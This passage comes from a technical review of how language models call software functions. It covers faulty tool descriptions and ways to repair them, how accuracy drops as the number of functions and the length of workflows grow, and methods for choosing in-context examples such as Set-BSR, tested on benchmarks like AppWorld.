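In the last line, "faulty" and "repaired" are the cost indices with each version of the description. With the faulty descriptions, GPT-5.6-luna, the weaker of two OpenAI models in the study, had a cost index between 13 and 14. About 60% of its runs gave wrong answers, and the fixed penalty for these accounted for nearly all of the index. On tasks that every method solved, the faulty text led to only 1.43 calls per correct answer, compared with 1.02 for the accurate text. The index therefore mainly measures how often the model failed, and wasted calls add only slightly to it.

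Of the wrong answers, 54% involved no rejected call, refusal or retry. In these cases, the function returned a well-formed result that didn't match what the user had asked for, and the model passed it on. A harness that checks only for errors would miss all of them.

The honest descriptions closed 98% of the gap, so the model could follow the rules once it had them. Automatic repair recovered much less. A method that rewrote each description from the schema alone closed 1%, because the missing rule was not in the schema. Other methods also read transcripts of the agent's past attempts, and they did better the more they read:

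- One transcript per tool closed 14% of the gap.
- Three per tool closed 25%.
- All 172 training transcripts closed 34%, taking the index from 13.35 to 9.16.

In a separate run, a method that also knew which answers were correct closed 58% of the gap, though a system in use would rarely have that information. Past attempts can evidently supply part of what a description lacks, but a mistake that produces no error message gives the rewriting model little to learn from. The measurements are noisy enough that when Huang evaluated the same description twice and compared the results, about one comparison in eight looked like an improvement. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

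Huang planted rules that a competent engineer would not guess, which makes the benchmark harder than working from ordinary documentation. Even so, GPT-5.6-sol, the stronger model, handled four of the 20 tools at close to the ideal cost using the faulty documentation. On part of the Berkeley leaderboard, it answered 62% of queries using the documentation as published.

Published documentation has similar faults, though. Of the 121 Berkeley queries that neither model answered, 50 involved a description that contradicted its own schema. In one music search function, for instance, the description lists "dontcare" as the value that matches any year, but the schema accepts only a whole number. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 servers that offer functions through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. It found that 3,449 of them gave wrong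 meanings for parameters and 3,093 were missing descriptions of return values.

### Showing what a function returns

Missing return values matter because the next call often depends on them. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, kept the documentation fixed and added records of real calls. Before any task, the model tried the functions in an isolated copy of the software and stored each call with its response. During a task, the harness added up to three relevant records to the prompt at each step. These records were not solved examples, since the calls served no user's request, but they isolate return values, which a trajectory contains and a description often lacks.

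DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open model, improved from 41.75% to 49.75% on 800 multi-turn Berkeley tasks. Its average gain over three repeat runs was 6.3 points. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-397B had higher starting scores and gained less, 4.5 and 1.6 points respectively.

Mao and colleagues then compared different kinds of added text, all cut to the same length. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. They tested the small Qwen model on a different set of 400 tasks, and no summary score is available for it.

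| Added to the prompt | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| The documentation again | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| Calls without responses | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| Calls with responses | 40.0 | 43.0 |
| A faithful summary of both | 40.2 | – |

Most of the benefit came from the responses. Calls alone did not help DeepSeek, although Anthropic saw a gain from sample inputs. The likely reason for the difference is that a model wrote these calls from the documentation, so they contained little that a model could not already work out, while a developer writing samples for `create_ticket` knows the service's conventions.

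The summary did as well as the raw records, so a description can supply the same knowledge if its writer has seen what the function returns. A careless summary loses that knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored 35.7% with brief notes it had written while trying out the functions, slightly below its score with nothing added.

### Functions that no example shows

The less informative an unseen function's name is, the more its description has to supply. When *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced function and argument names with meaningless ones, performance fell by about 3% on a collection of 1,200 functions with detailed descriptions, but dropped to nearly zero on two collections of generic tools. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) found that descriptions made little difference where names were already clear. Adding them lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 0.4 points on two text-sorting tasks, which involved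 choosing a label rather than calling functions.

Better descriptions can help a model use new functions, even ones nobody has tried. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite descriptions, at first with records of past calls and later without them. The model then rewrote descriptions of functions it had never seen, using only their existing definitions. GPT-4.1 completed 44.6% of multi-step requests with the new descriptions and 33.5% with the originals. The test supplied the correct result after each step, so a mistake in one call could not affect the next.

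One of the functions scores a place's walkability. Its original description was "Get Walk Score", and the entry for one argument listed films and television series, evidently copied from another service. The rewriting model filled in the valid ranges for latitude and longitude, which are the same everywhere, but it could not have supplied a private convention such as the "#". This difference probably explains why Guo and colleagues gained so much from definitions alone, while the schema-only method in SPRING-5 gained almost nothing.

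Trial calls like those Mao and colleagues recorded can reveal such conventions if the developer has a safe copy of the software to run them in. Otherwise someone has to write the conventions into the description, which is the model's only source of information about an unseen function.

Examples can help more with unseen combinations of functions, as the Home Search results showed. For the out-of-office request, an example that uses `get_head` and `list_email_accounts` together would show the missing connection between them. A sentence added to the description of `list_email_accounts`, explaining that `get_head` returns the employee identifier it needs, would also show this connection.

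## How does accuracy change with more functions and longer workflows?

Each extra function in the prompt adds a description for the model to process and another option it could wrongly choose. The out-of-office request needs the same four functions whether the office software has five or five hundred. To measure the effect of the extra functions, researchers always include the needed ones in the prompt, which rules out retrieval errors. In such tests, some models fail almost completely when the list is long, while the accuracy of others hardly changes.

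### Older and smaller models

In *LongFuncEval*, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 858 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard. They placed the correct function for each request in a list of others picked at random from the same benchmark. The smallest lists took up 8,192 tokens and averaged 49 functions, while the largest took up 120,000 tokens and averaged 741. They also varied the correct function's position from near the start of the list to near the end.

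The table gives the best and worst accuracy of seven of the models, in per cent, over all the sizes and positions.

| Model | Requests written for the test: best | Worst | Real users' requests: best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 76 | 82 | 60 |
| QwQ-32B | 91 | 45 | 79 | 34 |
| ToolACE-8B | 92 | 28 | 72 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 22 | 73 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 9 | 64 | 6 |
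| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92 | 2 | 76 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | 94 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

On the requests written for the test, the best scores all lie between 86% and 94%, but the worst lie anywhere between 0% and 76%. A good result with a short menu is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will handle a long one. (The paper's summary puts the drops at 7% to 85%, leaving out Mistral Large, but those percentages don't follow from its published scores.)

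The menus all fitted within the models' stated limits. The decline was clearest at the two largest sizes, with about 417 and 741 functions. Models commonly chose the wrong function or wrote calls in an invalid format. At the largest size, Mistral Large also became wordy and made up function names.

The right function's position in the list mattered more as the list grew. With about 741 functions, ToolACE-8B scored from 25% to 75% on one group of requests, depending on that position. ToolACE-8B and Llama 3.1 70B tended to do better when the right function came late in the list, whereas Granite 3.1 8B did worst when the function was in the middle. The worst scores in the table therefore reflect both a long list and a bad position. A developer can't avoid the bad positions by reordering the list, because different requests need different functions.

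For very small models, 20 functions can be too many. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) added random irrelevant functions to Berkeley requests that normally come with fewer than ten, bringing the total to 20 per request. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights.

| Model | Only the needed functions | Original list, under 10 | 20 functions |
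|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.9 | 64.1 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.2 | 70.8 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.9 | 77.0 | 69.2 |

On a second benchmark, ACEBench, the same change took the smallest model from 46.3% to 22.0% but the largest only from 59.9% to 58.6%.

The small model could still use most of these functions when it saw fewer at a time. Chen, Zhong and colleagues used a keyword search to pick the five most relevant functions, then put each in a separate group with three of the others. A sixth group held all five. The model attempted a call from each group, and a program discarded any call with an unknown function, a wrong argument name or a value of the wrong type. The model then chose again among the functions that were left.

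With 20 functions, this procedure raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 37.0% to 63.1%. It added only 6.5 points on the original short lists, so most of the gain seems to have come from breaking up the long list. The procedure needs up to seven model calls per request.

*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline with invented distractors. The questions depend on hidden data that the model can read only through functions, such as a table of prices and quantities to multiply and add up. In rounds of 400 questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 67.7% correctly with 15 functions and 50.8% with 120. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, fell from 44.6% with 30 functions to 34.5% with 240.

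However, this test has little to do with choosing functions, because every available function runs once and the model reads a line of output from each. An ordinary agent sees only the results of calls it decided to make. Here, distractors with names such as TaxCalc return plausible numbers derived from the same data, so the hard part for the model is ignoring a hundred or more wrong numbers.

Even the 15-function menu, which included eight distractors, affected some models much more than others. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues cut the menu to the three to seven functions that had been useful on earlier questions of the same kind, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 56.5% to 81.5%, while Qwen2.5-14B's rose only from 88.0% to 91.8%.

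### Newer models

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) varied the set of available functions in much longer tasks. The agent investigates a natural disaster from a collection of about 34 files, for example by finding the right temperature records for a heat wave and calculating statistics from them. Six general functions are enough for every task: find files, read a file, search text, inspect a table, run Python code and submit the answer. The larger sets add specialised functions for weather, maps, satellite images and other areas.

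The model was GPT-5.5. The score, out of 100, gives equal weight to the answer and the quality of the investigation. Another language model helps judge both.

| Functions | 6 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 100 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 65.0 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 55.2 |

The full menu of functions scored 9.8 points below the smallest and used 19% more tokens, but the score didn't decline steadily in between. Adding four functions lowered it by 6.3 points, while adding 94 lowered it by only 1.5. Some of this is probably chance, because the published averages imply that there were only about 20 tasks. When Cui, Yin and colleagues replaced the functions' names with meaningless ones on the same tasks, the score fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 23.6 to a rise of 6.3. The 9.8-point drop could easily be much smaller in a larger sample.

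Cui, Yin and colleagues suggest that the specialised functions led the agent to use related methods with different assumptions about units or time periods, and then to mix their results. The agent also opened fewer files per task with 170 functions (9.6) than with six (12.8). Many of the added functions were reasonable to use, but the agent did no better with them.

Adding unrelated functions seems to reduce recent models' accuracy only slightly. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, tested 14 Claude and GPT models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each model answered 31 Berkeley requests twice, first with only the functions it needed and then with decoys from unrelated subjects added to bring the total to 128. Average accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points, with ten models doing worse and four doing better.

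Each of the 31 requests accounts for 3.2 points, so the average loss is less than one request per model. The largest drop, GPT-5-nano's from 74.2% to 64.5%, is three requests. The test can rule out a large drop across the models at 128 functions, but it is too small to rank them or detect a loss of a few points in any one model. Its functions only return their arguments, so the test measures whether a model writes the right call, not whether it completes the task.

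When the same models wrote their calls as Python code, using functions defined in a code module, accuracy rose by 5.5 points with the larger set of functions. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini account for nearly all of that rise, and they often wrote code that would not run, so the rise doesn't show that decoy functions help.

Adding similar functions makes a harder test than adding unrelated ones. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) compared sets of 8, 32 and 128 functions in which every added function was a near-duplicate of one the task needed. A duplicate might read the same kind of record in a different region or workspace. The tasks come from 36 families of office requests, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. Within a family, the request, the facts and the correct decision stay the same as functions are added.

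Across 21 configurations (a model with its provider and settings), going from 8 to 128 functions lowered success by 12.3 points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6). That interval is much narrower than the two smaller studies could give. In these runs, the list of functions was cut to the needed ones after the model's first correct call. When the full list stayed in the prompt throughout, success fell by 17.5 points.

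Most of the 12.3 points came from a limit on the length of the model's output. The harness allowed 1,024 tokens per response and ended the task if the model exceeded that. This is plenty for a call, since half of the responses in successful runs took 152 tokens or fewer. But for some models the limit also covers the reasoning they write before a call, and a longer list of functions evidently gives them more to reason about. The share of runs that hit the limit rose from 1.6% with 8 functions to 13.6% with 128.

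Six configurations that often exceeded the token limit lost 43.7 points in success rate with the larger set of functions. When Xu, Dong and colleagues raised the limit to 16,384 tokens, the loss shrank to 2.7 points. The eight configurations that never exceeded the limit changed by at most 2.8 points, even under the original limit. Most of the first group's failures occurred before any function had been chosen, so a developer who saw only the success rates would wrongly conclude that these configurations can't tell similar functions apart.

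The near-duplicates were easier to reject because every request contained a label showing which functions applied, and the instructions told the model to match it. Real software often has similar functions with no such label. For example, an office might have one function for personal accounts and another for shared mailboxes, and a request that refers to "the head of design" wouldn't show which one to call.

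### Longer workflows

Each additional call is another chance to make a mistake. If each call succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the result, then a workflow of n calls succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, the four-call out-of-office workflow would succeed 92% of the time, and a 20-call workflow would succeed 67% of the time.

Both assumptions can fail. A model that receives an error message can correct its call, which makes long workflows more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Errors may also be connected. For example, a model that misunderstands "head of design" at the start will make three more calls about the wrong person because of that one mistake.

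Tasks that need several calls tend to have low success rates. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave agents 361 tasks in desktop programs, which they could complete by clicking and typing or by calling functions. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 43.3% of all tasks within 50 steps, but only 16.7% of those that needed four rounds of function calls. It completed none of these four-round tasks when it could only click and type.

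That comparison can't isolate the effect of workflow length, because a task with four rounds of calls probably differs from a simpler one in other ways too. The agents' results also don't show the effect of offering many functions at once. OSWorld-MCP has 158 functions, but including them all would have made the prompt too long, so a retriever chose which ones the agent saw. Some of the failures may be due to the retriever.

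Xu, Dong and colleagues lengthened the workflow while keeping the question and answer the same. The model must read two records to find the evidence in the short version of a task, and six in the long version. Some tasks also require one action at the end. Averaged over all configurations, the longer workflow changed success by +0.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +2.8. If each read had failed independently 2% of the time, the four extra reads would have lowered success by about seven points.

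Individual results varied widely around the average. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 30.6 points on the longer workflows, while HY4 Preview gained 34.7. The three largest gains came from configurations that did badly on the easiest version. The harness stopped any run that went more than two calls over the minimum, which might explain some of these gains. A model that habitually reads six records would exceed the limit on a two-record task but stay within it on a six-record task.

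Having 128 functions didn't reliably hurt accuracy more in longer workflows, either. The loss was slightly smaller on the longer tasks, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Xu, Dong and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

#### Chains of up to 20 calls

Patel, Sen and colleagues tested models on 52 chains of 2 to 20 calls. In one short chain, the model has to find the circumference of a circle and then the perimeter of a square whose side has that length. The models made their calls in two ways. With JSON, the structured text format of the schema shown earlier, a model writes one call and waits for the result before writing the next. With code, it writes the whole chain as one Python script. The table shows the percentage of chains in which every call was correct, for seven of the 14 models.

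| Model | JSON calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8 | 96.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.8 | 94.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.1 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 40.4 |

Across all 14 models, JSON calls averaged 88% and code 85%. GPT-4.1 lowered the code average because it wrote the symbols for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made its longer scripts invalid. Without GPT-4.1, the averages are 87% for JSON and 89% for code. Of the 14 models, six did better with code, seven did better with JSON, and one did equally well with both.

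According to Patel, Sen and colleagues, code outperforms JSON as chains get longer, leading by 18.8 points on chains of 12 or more calls. They attribute this to the extra turn that JSON needs for each call. That figure comes from between 10 and 17 of the 52 chains, because most have five calls or fewer. It suggests that JSON calls become less reliable over long chains, but doesn't show by how much for any particular model.

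The chains also don't show how often models correctly pass one function's return value to the next, which most real workflows depend on. Since these functions only repeat their arguments, a model writing code has to work out the intermediate values itself. For the circle and the square, it put the formula for the circumference into its script and passed the answer on. No model could calculate the design department's identifier this way. In real software, a script would pass on whatever `find_department` returned, as the out-of-office workflow does with `dept`.

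In some long workflows, no call depends on another's result. Looking up the population of 30 countries, for example, takes 30 independent calls. On 32 such requests, with 7 to 48 calls each, all five Claude models made every required call using JSON. With JSON, GPT-5 began omitting calls on requests that needed more than 13, and it completed 71.9% of the requests, compared with 96.9% when it could write a loop in code.

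Patel, Sen and colleagues then increased the number of calls required until Claude Sonnet 5 failed. Sonnet 5 made every call when the task required up to 70, made them all in 75% of attempts at 72, and never made them all at 100. GPT-5.6 Sol still made all 100. Sonnet 5 also made all 100 when it used code, so its failure came from writing out so many separate calls, not from losing track of the countries.

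#### Results that pile up

In an ordinary workflow, the result of each call stays in the prompt, so the model has more to search through at every step. Kate and colleagues tested this with 566 questions about travel data, such as what cleanliness rating one rental car in a long list had. The models only had to read a result, not choose a function. As the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 69% to 64% for GPT-4o, from 74% to 35% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 72% to 6% for Mistral Large.

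Kate and colleagues also measured whether models could use information from early in a conversation in a later function call. They adapted 100 conversations from ComplexFuncBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Du and colleagues made up of multi-step travel requests. In one version, the user mentions a fact near the start, such as where the office is, and much later asks for something that depends on it, such as the weather there. In the other, the fact comes from an earlier function result.

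The table shows the percentage of correct calls at two conversation lengths.

| Model | User's words: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens | Function result: 10,000 tokens | 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | 99 | 38 | 19 |
| BitAgent-8B | 49 | 28 | 87 | 32 |
| ToolACE-8B | 24 | 10 | 91 | 29 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 15 | 5 | 82 | 4 |

Llama 3.1 70B reliably retrieved information from user messages, however long the conversation. It was much worse at retrieving the same kind of information from function results. The three smaller models could do this in short conversations but mostly failed in long ones. Workflows like the out-of-office one depend on retrieving information from function results, because the identifiers that link one call to the next appear only there.

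These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer tests don't repeat the experiment. Xu, Dong and colleagues got steady results with six records, which suggests that newer models manage short workflows well. But the returned records averaged well under 2,000 bytes in total per run, so these results don't show what happens when one call returns a hundred hotels.

### Why no single number of functions is too many

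Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than two fifths of its accuracy when the number of functions rose to 20. When the number rose to 128, the 14 models that Patel, Sen and colleagues tested failed on fewer than one additional request in 31. A fixed limit of 30 functions, for example, would be too high for Qwen2.5-1.5B and needlessly strict for most of the others.

The studies differ most obviously in the models they tested, but those that found collapse also used far more functions. Kate and colleagues saw the clearest decline at about 417 and 741 functions, while the tests on newer models stop at 128 or 170. GPT-4o was tested in both kinds of study. It lost two requests out of 31 with 128 functions, and its accuracy ranged from 94% down to 76% with up to 741. Those results are compatible, but they don't show how a leading model of late 2026 would do with 700 functions in its prompt.

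The number of functions is also only a rough measure of how much text their definitions add to the prompt. Definitions average about 160 tokens each in LongFuncEval. Those in ToolBottleneckBench take up about 430 bytes each, or roughly 110 tokens, and the `set_auto_reply` schema takes about 80 tokens. A hundred functions with long descriptions and nested arguments can therefore take up more of the prompt than two hundred simple ones.

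Accuracy also depends on the kind of functions added. When a request is about email, a model can easily rule out a currency converter, but it has to compare two email functions in detail. In EarthVerse, the added functions were useful ones that the tasks happened not to need, while in the test by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, the added functions put wrong answers directly into the prompt. A developer can therefore learn little about accuracy with 120 functions of one kind from a test with 120 of another.

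Finally, the harness's limits can turn a small difficulty into a large drop in the success rate, as the output limit did in ToolBottleneckBench. Xu, Dong and colleagues found that 91.5% of all failures in their main tests ended when the run hit one of these limits, and only 5.5% were wrong conclusions. When a study doesn't report its limits, its success rate may reflect them as much as the set of functions offered.

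A developer can measure how extra functions affect accuracy by running the same requests twice, once with only the functions the requests need and once with all the available functions. The correct function should come early in the list for some requests and late for others. It also helps to count runs that hit an output limit separately, because raising the limit may fix them without removing any functions.

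## Which examples should go into the prompt?

A company that saves its successful workflows may soon have thousands of them, but only a few fit in a prompt. The usual way to choose examples is to take the past requests most similar to the new one, as Xu and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 three examples per request. This method is less reliable for unseen combinations of functions, because the most similar requests may all show the same half of the solution.

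### Ranking by similarity

Top-k retrieval works for solved examples much as it does for functions. The system embeds the stored requests once, in advance, and saves each embedding next to the workflow. When a new request arrives, the system embeds it too, ranks the stored requests by cosine similarity and copies the top k into the prompt, together with their workflows. The comparison normally uses the requests alone, because the new one has no workflow yet. For two embeddings u and v, the score is

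```
cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)
```

where u · v multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no readable meaning. Suppose they had only three numbers, measuring how much a text concerns automatic replies, finding a person, and sending messages. "Turn on the out-of-office reply for the head of design" might then become (3, 2, 0). The table shows a pool of four solved examples.

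| Stored request | Functions used | Embedding | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Turn on the out-of-office reply for Tom Reed | `list_email_accounts`, `set_auto_reply` | (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 |
| B: Turn off Ana Silva's automatic reply | `list_email_accounts`, `set_auto_reply` | (3, 1, 1) | 0.92 |
| C: Tell the head of finance that the audit starts on Monday | `find_department`, `get_head`, `send_email` | (0, 2, 2) | 0.39 |
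| D: Email the agenda to Ana Silva | `send_email` | (0, 1, 3) | 0.18 |

For A, the calculation is (3×4 + 2×1 + 0×0) / (3.61 × 4.12) = 0.94. With k = 2, the system picks A and B, which use the same two functions in the same order. B adds almost nothing to A, and neither shows how to look up a department's head. A and C together cover all four functions the request needs, but C scores far too low to be picked because most of it is about an audit.

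*Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a request to add a calendar meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow. Similarity ranking retrieves two near-paraphrases about a meeting or an appointment with Jim tomorrow. Neither mentions a manager, so neither contains the function `FindManager`. A less similar example, about a meeting next week with Doug and his boss, does contain it.

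### Matching the request word by word

Part of the difficulty is that a single embedding has to summarise a whole sentence. BERTScore-Recall (BSR) compares individual words instead. A language model gives each word, or piece of a word, its own embedding, which depends on the words around it. For each word in the new request, BSR finds the most similar word in the stored one, then averages these best matches:

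```
BSR(x, z) = Σᵢ wᵢ × maxⱼ (xᵢ · zⱼ)
```

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word of the new request x, zⱼ is the embedding of the j-th word of the stored request z, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The embeddings have length 1, so xᵢ · zⱼ is their cosine similarity. Gupta, Gardner and Singh weighted every word equally in their main tests.

"Recall" means that the score measures how much of the new request appears in the stored one. Extra words in the stored request don't lower the score, so C loses no points for its audit. Precision, the reverse measure, is how much of the stored request appears in the new one. With Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, precision averaged 54.3% accuracy, against 61.2% for recall.

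BSR still scores each example separately and can therefore pick two that match the same words. The set version scores a group of examples Z together:

```
Set-BSR(x, Z) = Σᵢ wᵢ × max over z in Z of [ maxⱼ (xᵢ · zⱼ) ]
```

The score now counts each word of the request once, using its best match anywhere in the group of examples. A second example that matches the same words no better than the first doesn't raise the score.

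The following table uses invented match scores and treats four phrases from the out-of-office request as single words.

| Part of the request | A | B | C | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn on | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| out-of-office reply | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| head | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| design | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.53** | **0.50** | **0.60** | **0.93** |

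Ordinary BSR ranks A first and B second, so it selects the same examples as cosine similarity. The set score favors C over B as the second example because adding B to A does not raise the score, while adding C raises it from 0.60 to 0.93.

Trying every possible group would take too long with a large pool. Gupta, Gardner and Singh build the group one example at a time:

```
chosen = empty      (all examples picked so far)
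round  = empty      (examples in the current round)

until chosen holds k examples:
    find the unused example z that gives round + z the highest set score
    if the first pick of a round, or if z raises the score:
        add z to chosen and to round
    otherwise:
        empty round and start again
```

In the office example, the procedure picks A, then C. If k is 3, it needs one more example, but none of the rest improves the match for any word, so it starts a new round and picks B, the best of those left. This greedy method may miss the best group, but the set score is submodular, meaning an example never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller one inside it. With submodular scores, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach a fixed fraction of the best possible score.

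### Where set selection helps

The strongest evidence for set selection comes from tests in which Codex translated requests, such as the one about Jim, into formal commands. It received eight examples chosen from a pool of up to 44,000. The table's first column of results covers ordinary requests, and the second covers requests that combine elements the pool seldom shows together, much like the unseen combinations in function calling. BM25 is a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rarer words.

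| Selection rule | Ordinary requests, % correct | New combinations, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| Cosine similarity | 54.7 | 11.9 |
| BM25 | 65.4 | 29.4 |
| BSR | 72.5 | 31.5 |
| Set-BSR | 75.7 | 61.2 |

Set selection added 3.2 points to BSR's score on ordinary requests and 29.7 points on new combinations, nearly doubling the score there. Across several collections of this kind, its advantage over cosine similarity was also larger for stronger models, at 7.0 points for the small GPT-Neo and 16.9 for Codex.

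Choosing examples that cover different parts of a request helps little when the request has only one part. On school maths problems, Set-BSR scored 67.4% and BSR 68.1%. On judging whether a text is positive or negative, GPT-Neo scored 61.5% with Set-BSR and 90.9% with BSR. Gupta, Gardner and Singh point out that the search for uncovered words can bring in examples that have little to do with the task.

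Their method can also match only the wording of the request, and the out-of-office request doesn't mention email accounts. The chosen pair contains `list_email_accounts` only because A's own task required it. If a workflow needs a step that the request doesn't mention and no similarly worded example includes, choosing examples that cover every word of the request won't reveal it.

### A test with 457 functions

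Two of the same researchers later tried these rules on an agent that carries out long tasks. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses AppWorld, a benchmark with 457 functions in nine simulated apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment app Venmo. A typical task is to request $13 from a friend on Venmo with a note about yesterday's meal.

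The agent, GPT-4o, repeatedly writes a thought, runs Python code that calls functions, and reads the output. The prompt doesn't contain all 457 schemas, so the agent has to look up the functions it needs. A task counts as complete only if all its automatic checks pass, including a check that the agent changed nothing it shouldn't have.

AppWorld supplied 147 tasks for building an example pool, without solutions in a form the agent could use. Gupta and colleagues had GPT-4o produce them:

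1. The agent attempted each task, and AppWorld's checks showed whether it had succeeded.
2. Each success went into the pool as a full trajectory, with the agent's thoughts, its code and what the code returned.
3. On the tasks that remained, the agent tried again, each time with the most similar trajectory from the pool in its prompt.

This procedure yielded trajectories for 141 of the 147 tasks. Nobody had to write a solution by hand, but the procedure requires a reliable check for every task, and few companies have such checks for their past requests.

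The main test had 168 new tasks in the same apps, made up of 56 scenarios with three variants each. The fixed example in the table is a simplified trajectory that a person wrote. The other examples come from the pool. "Reliable" is the percentage of tasks that the agent completed in repeated runs, and "all variants" is the percentage of scenarios in which it completed all three variants.

| Examples in the prompt | Completed, % | Reliable, % | All variants, % | Steps |
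|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 22.0 | 15.2 | 21.9 |
| One fixed | 50.6 | 40.5 | 30.4 | 14.6 |
| One random | 58.9 | 43.5 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| One by cosine | 64.0 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 13.4 |
| One by BSR | 61.0 | 52.4 | 44.6 | 13.5 |
| Two random | 58.9 | 45.8 | 33.9 | 13.8 |
| Two by cosine | 63.7 | 57.1 | 44.6 | 12.6 |
| Two by BSR | 64.9 | 59.5 | 50.0 | 12.2 |
| Two by Set-BSR | 65.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 | 11.5 |

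A trajectory picked at random from the pool raises completion by 23.8 points, more than three quarters of the 30.7 points that the best method gains. Since a random trajectory is often about a different task, it probably helps by showing things that apply to most tasks, such as how to log in to an app, look up a function or report that the task is finished. It also raises completion more than the handwritten example does, perhaps because it shows real outputs and a working style the model would use itself.

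The differences between selection rules are much less certain. Each of the 168 tasks is worth 0.6 percentage points, so the gap between choosing one example by cosine similarity and choosing two by set selection is about three tasks. If the tasks were independent, a score near 65% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. Comparing two rules on the same tasks reduces that uncertainty somewhat, but the tasks come in groups of three variants, which increases it. These results don't show which of cosine similarity, BSR or set selection leads to the most completed tasks.

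Choosing a relevant example seems to matter more for reliability. With one example chosen by cosine similarity, the agent completed 57.1% of tasks reliably, 13.6 points more than with a random example. Some of this gap may arise because random selection can give the agent a good example in one run and a poor one in the next. With two examples chosen by set selection, the agent completed every variant in 30 of the 56 scenarios, compared with 25 for two chosen by cosine similarity. This is consistent with set selection being better, but a difference of five scenarios is small.

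#### Apps that no example shows

A second, harder test had 417 tasks and involved apps that are not in the pool. GPT-4o completed 33.6% of these tasks with the fixed example and 38.7% with two trajectories chosen by set selection. The share of scenarios in which it completed every variant rose from 18.0% to 24.8%.

The gain of 5.1 points amounts to about 21 tasks. None of the trajectories could have shown the agent how to call the new apps' functions, so it had to learn those from the documentation. The trajectories may have helped with the familiar apps that a task also used, or with habits that carry over, such as reading every page of a long list of results. The fixed example was also shorter, handwritten and alone in the prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from choosing the examples well.

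The best of eleven agents made by training the open model Qwen-2.5-32B on AppWorld completed 71.3% of the first set of tasks and 45.7% of the second. GPT-4o with selected examples beat most of the other ten.

#### Whole trajectories and short snippets

The agent's prompt includes each example trajectory again at every step. Gupta and colleagues estimate that each additional trajectory adds about 100,000 tokens per task, which implies roughly 8,000 tokens per trajectory over 12 or 13 steps. Using two trajectories instead of one raised the average cost of a task by 40%. An example can offset some of the tokens it adds by shortening the run. With one example, the number of steps fell from 21.9 to 13.4, but a second saved only about one more step.

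Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested snippets. After each step, the system compares the agent's latest thought, such as that it needs to log in to Venmo, with the thoughts in the stored trajectories. It selects at most two matches with a BSR score of at least 0.85. For each match, it copies the matching step and the one after it to the end of the prompt, where text tends to influence models more. The system removes these snippets after one step.

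Snippets add few tokens and generally improved results, but less than whole trajectories did. When the prompt already held two well-chosen trajectories, adding snippets left completion at 65.8% on the first test and lowered it from 38.7% to 38.2% on the test with new apps. Snippets seem most useful when the token budget is too small for whole trajectories.

Splitting the task was another way to shorten the examples. A planner divided each task into about six subtasks, and the agent was then given trajectories only for similar subtasks. Even with more examples, this agent did worse than the one that handled the whole task. Gupta and colleagues think this is because the planner had to commit to its subtasks before any results were available.

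### Choosing by functions and workflows

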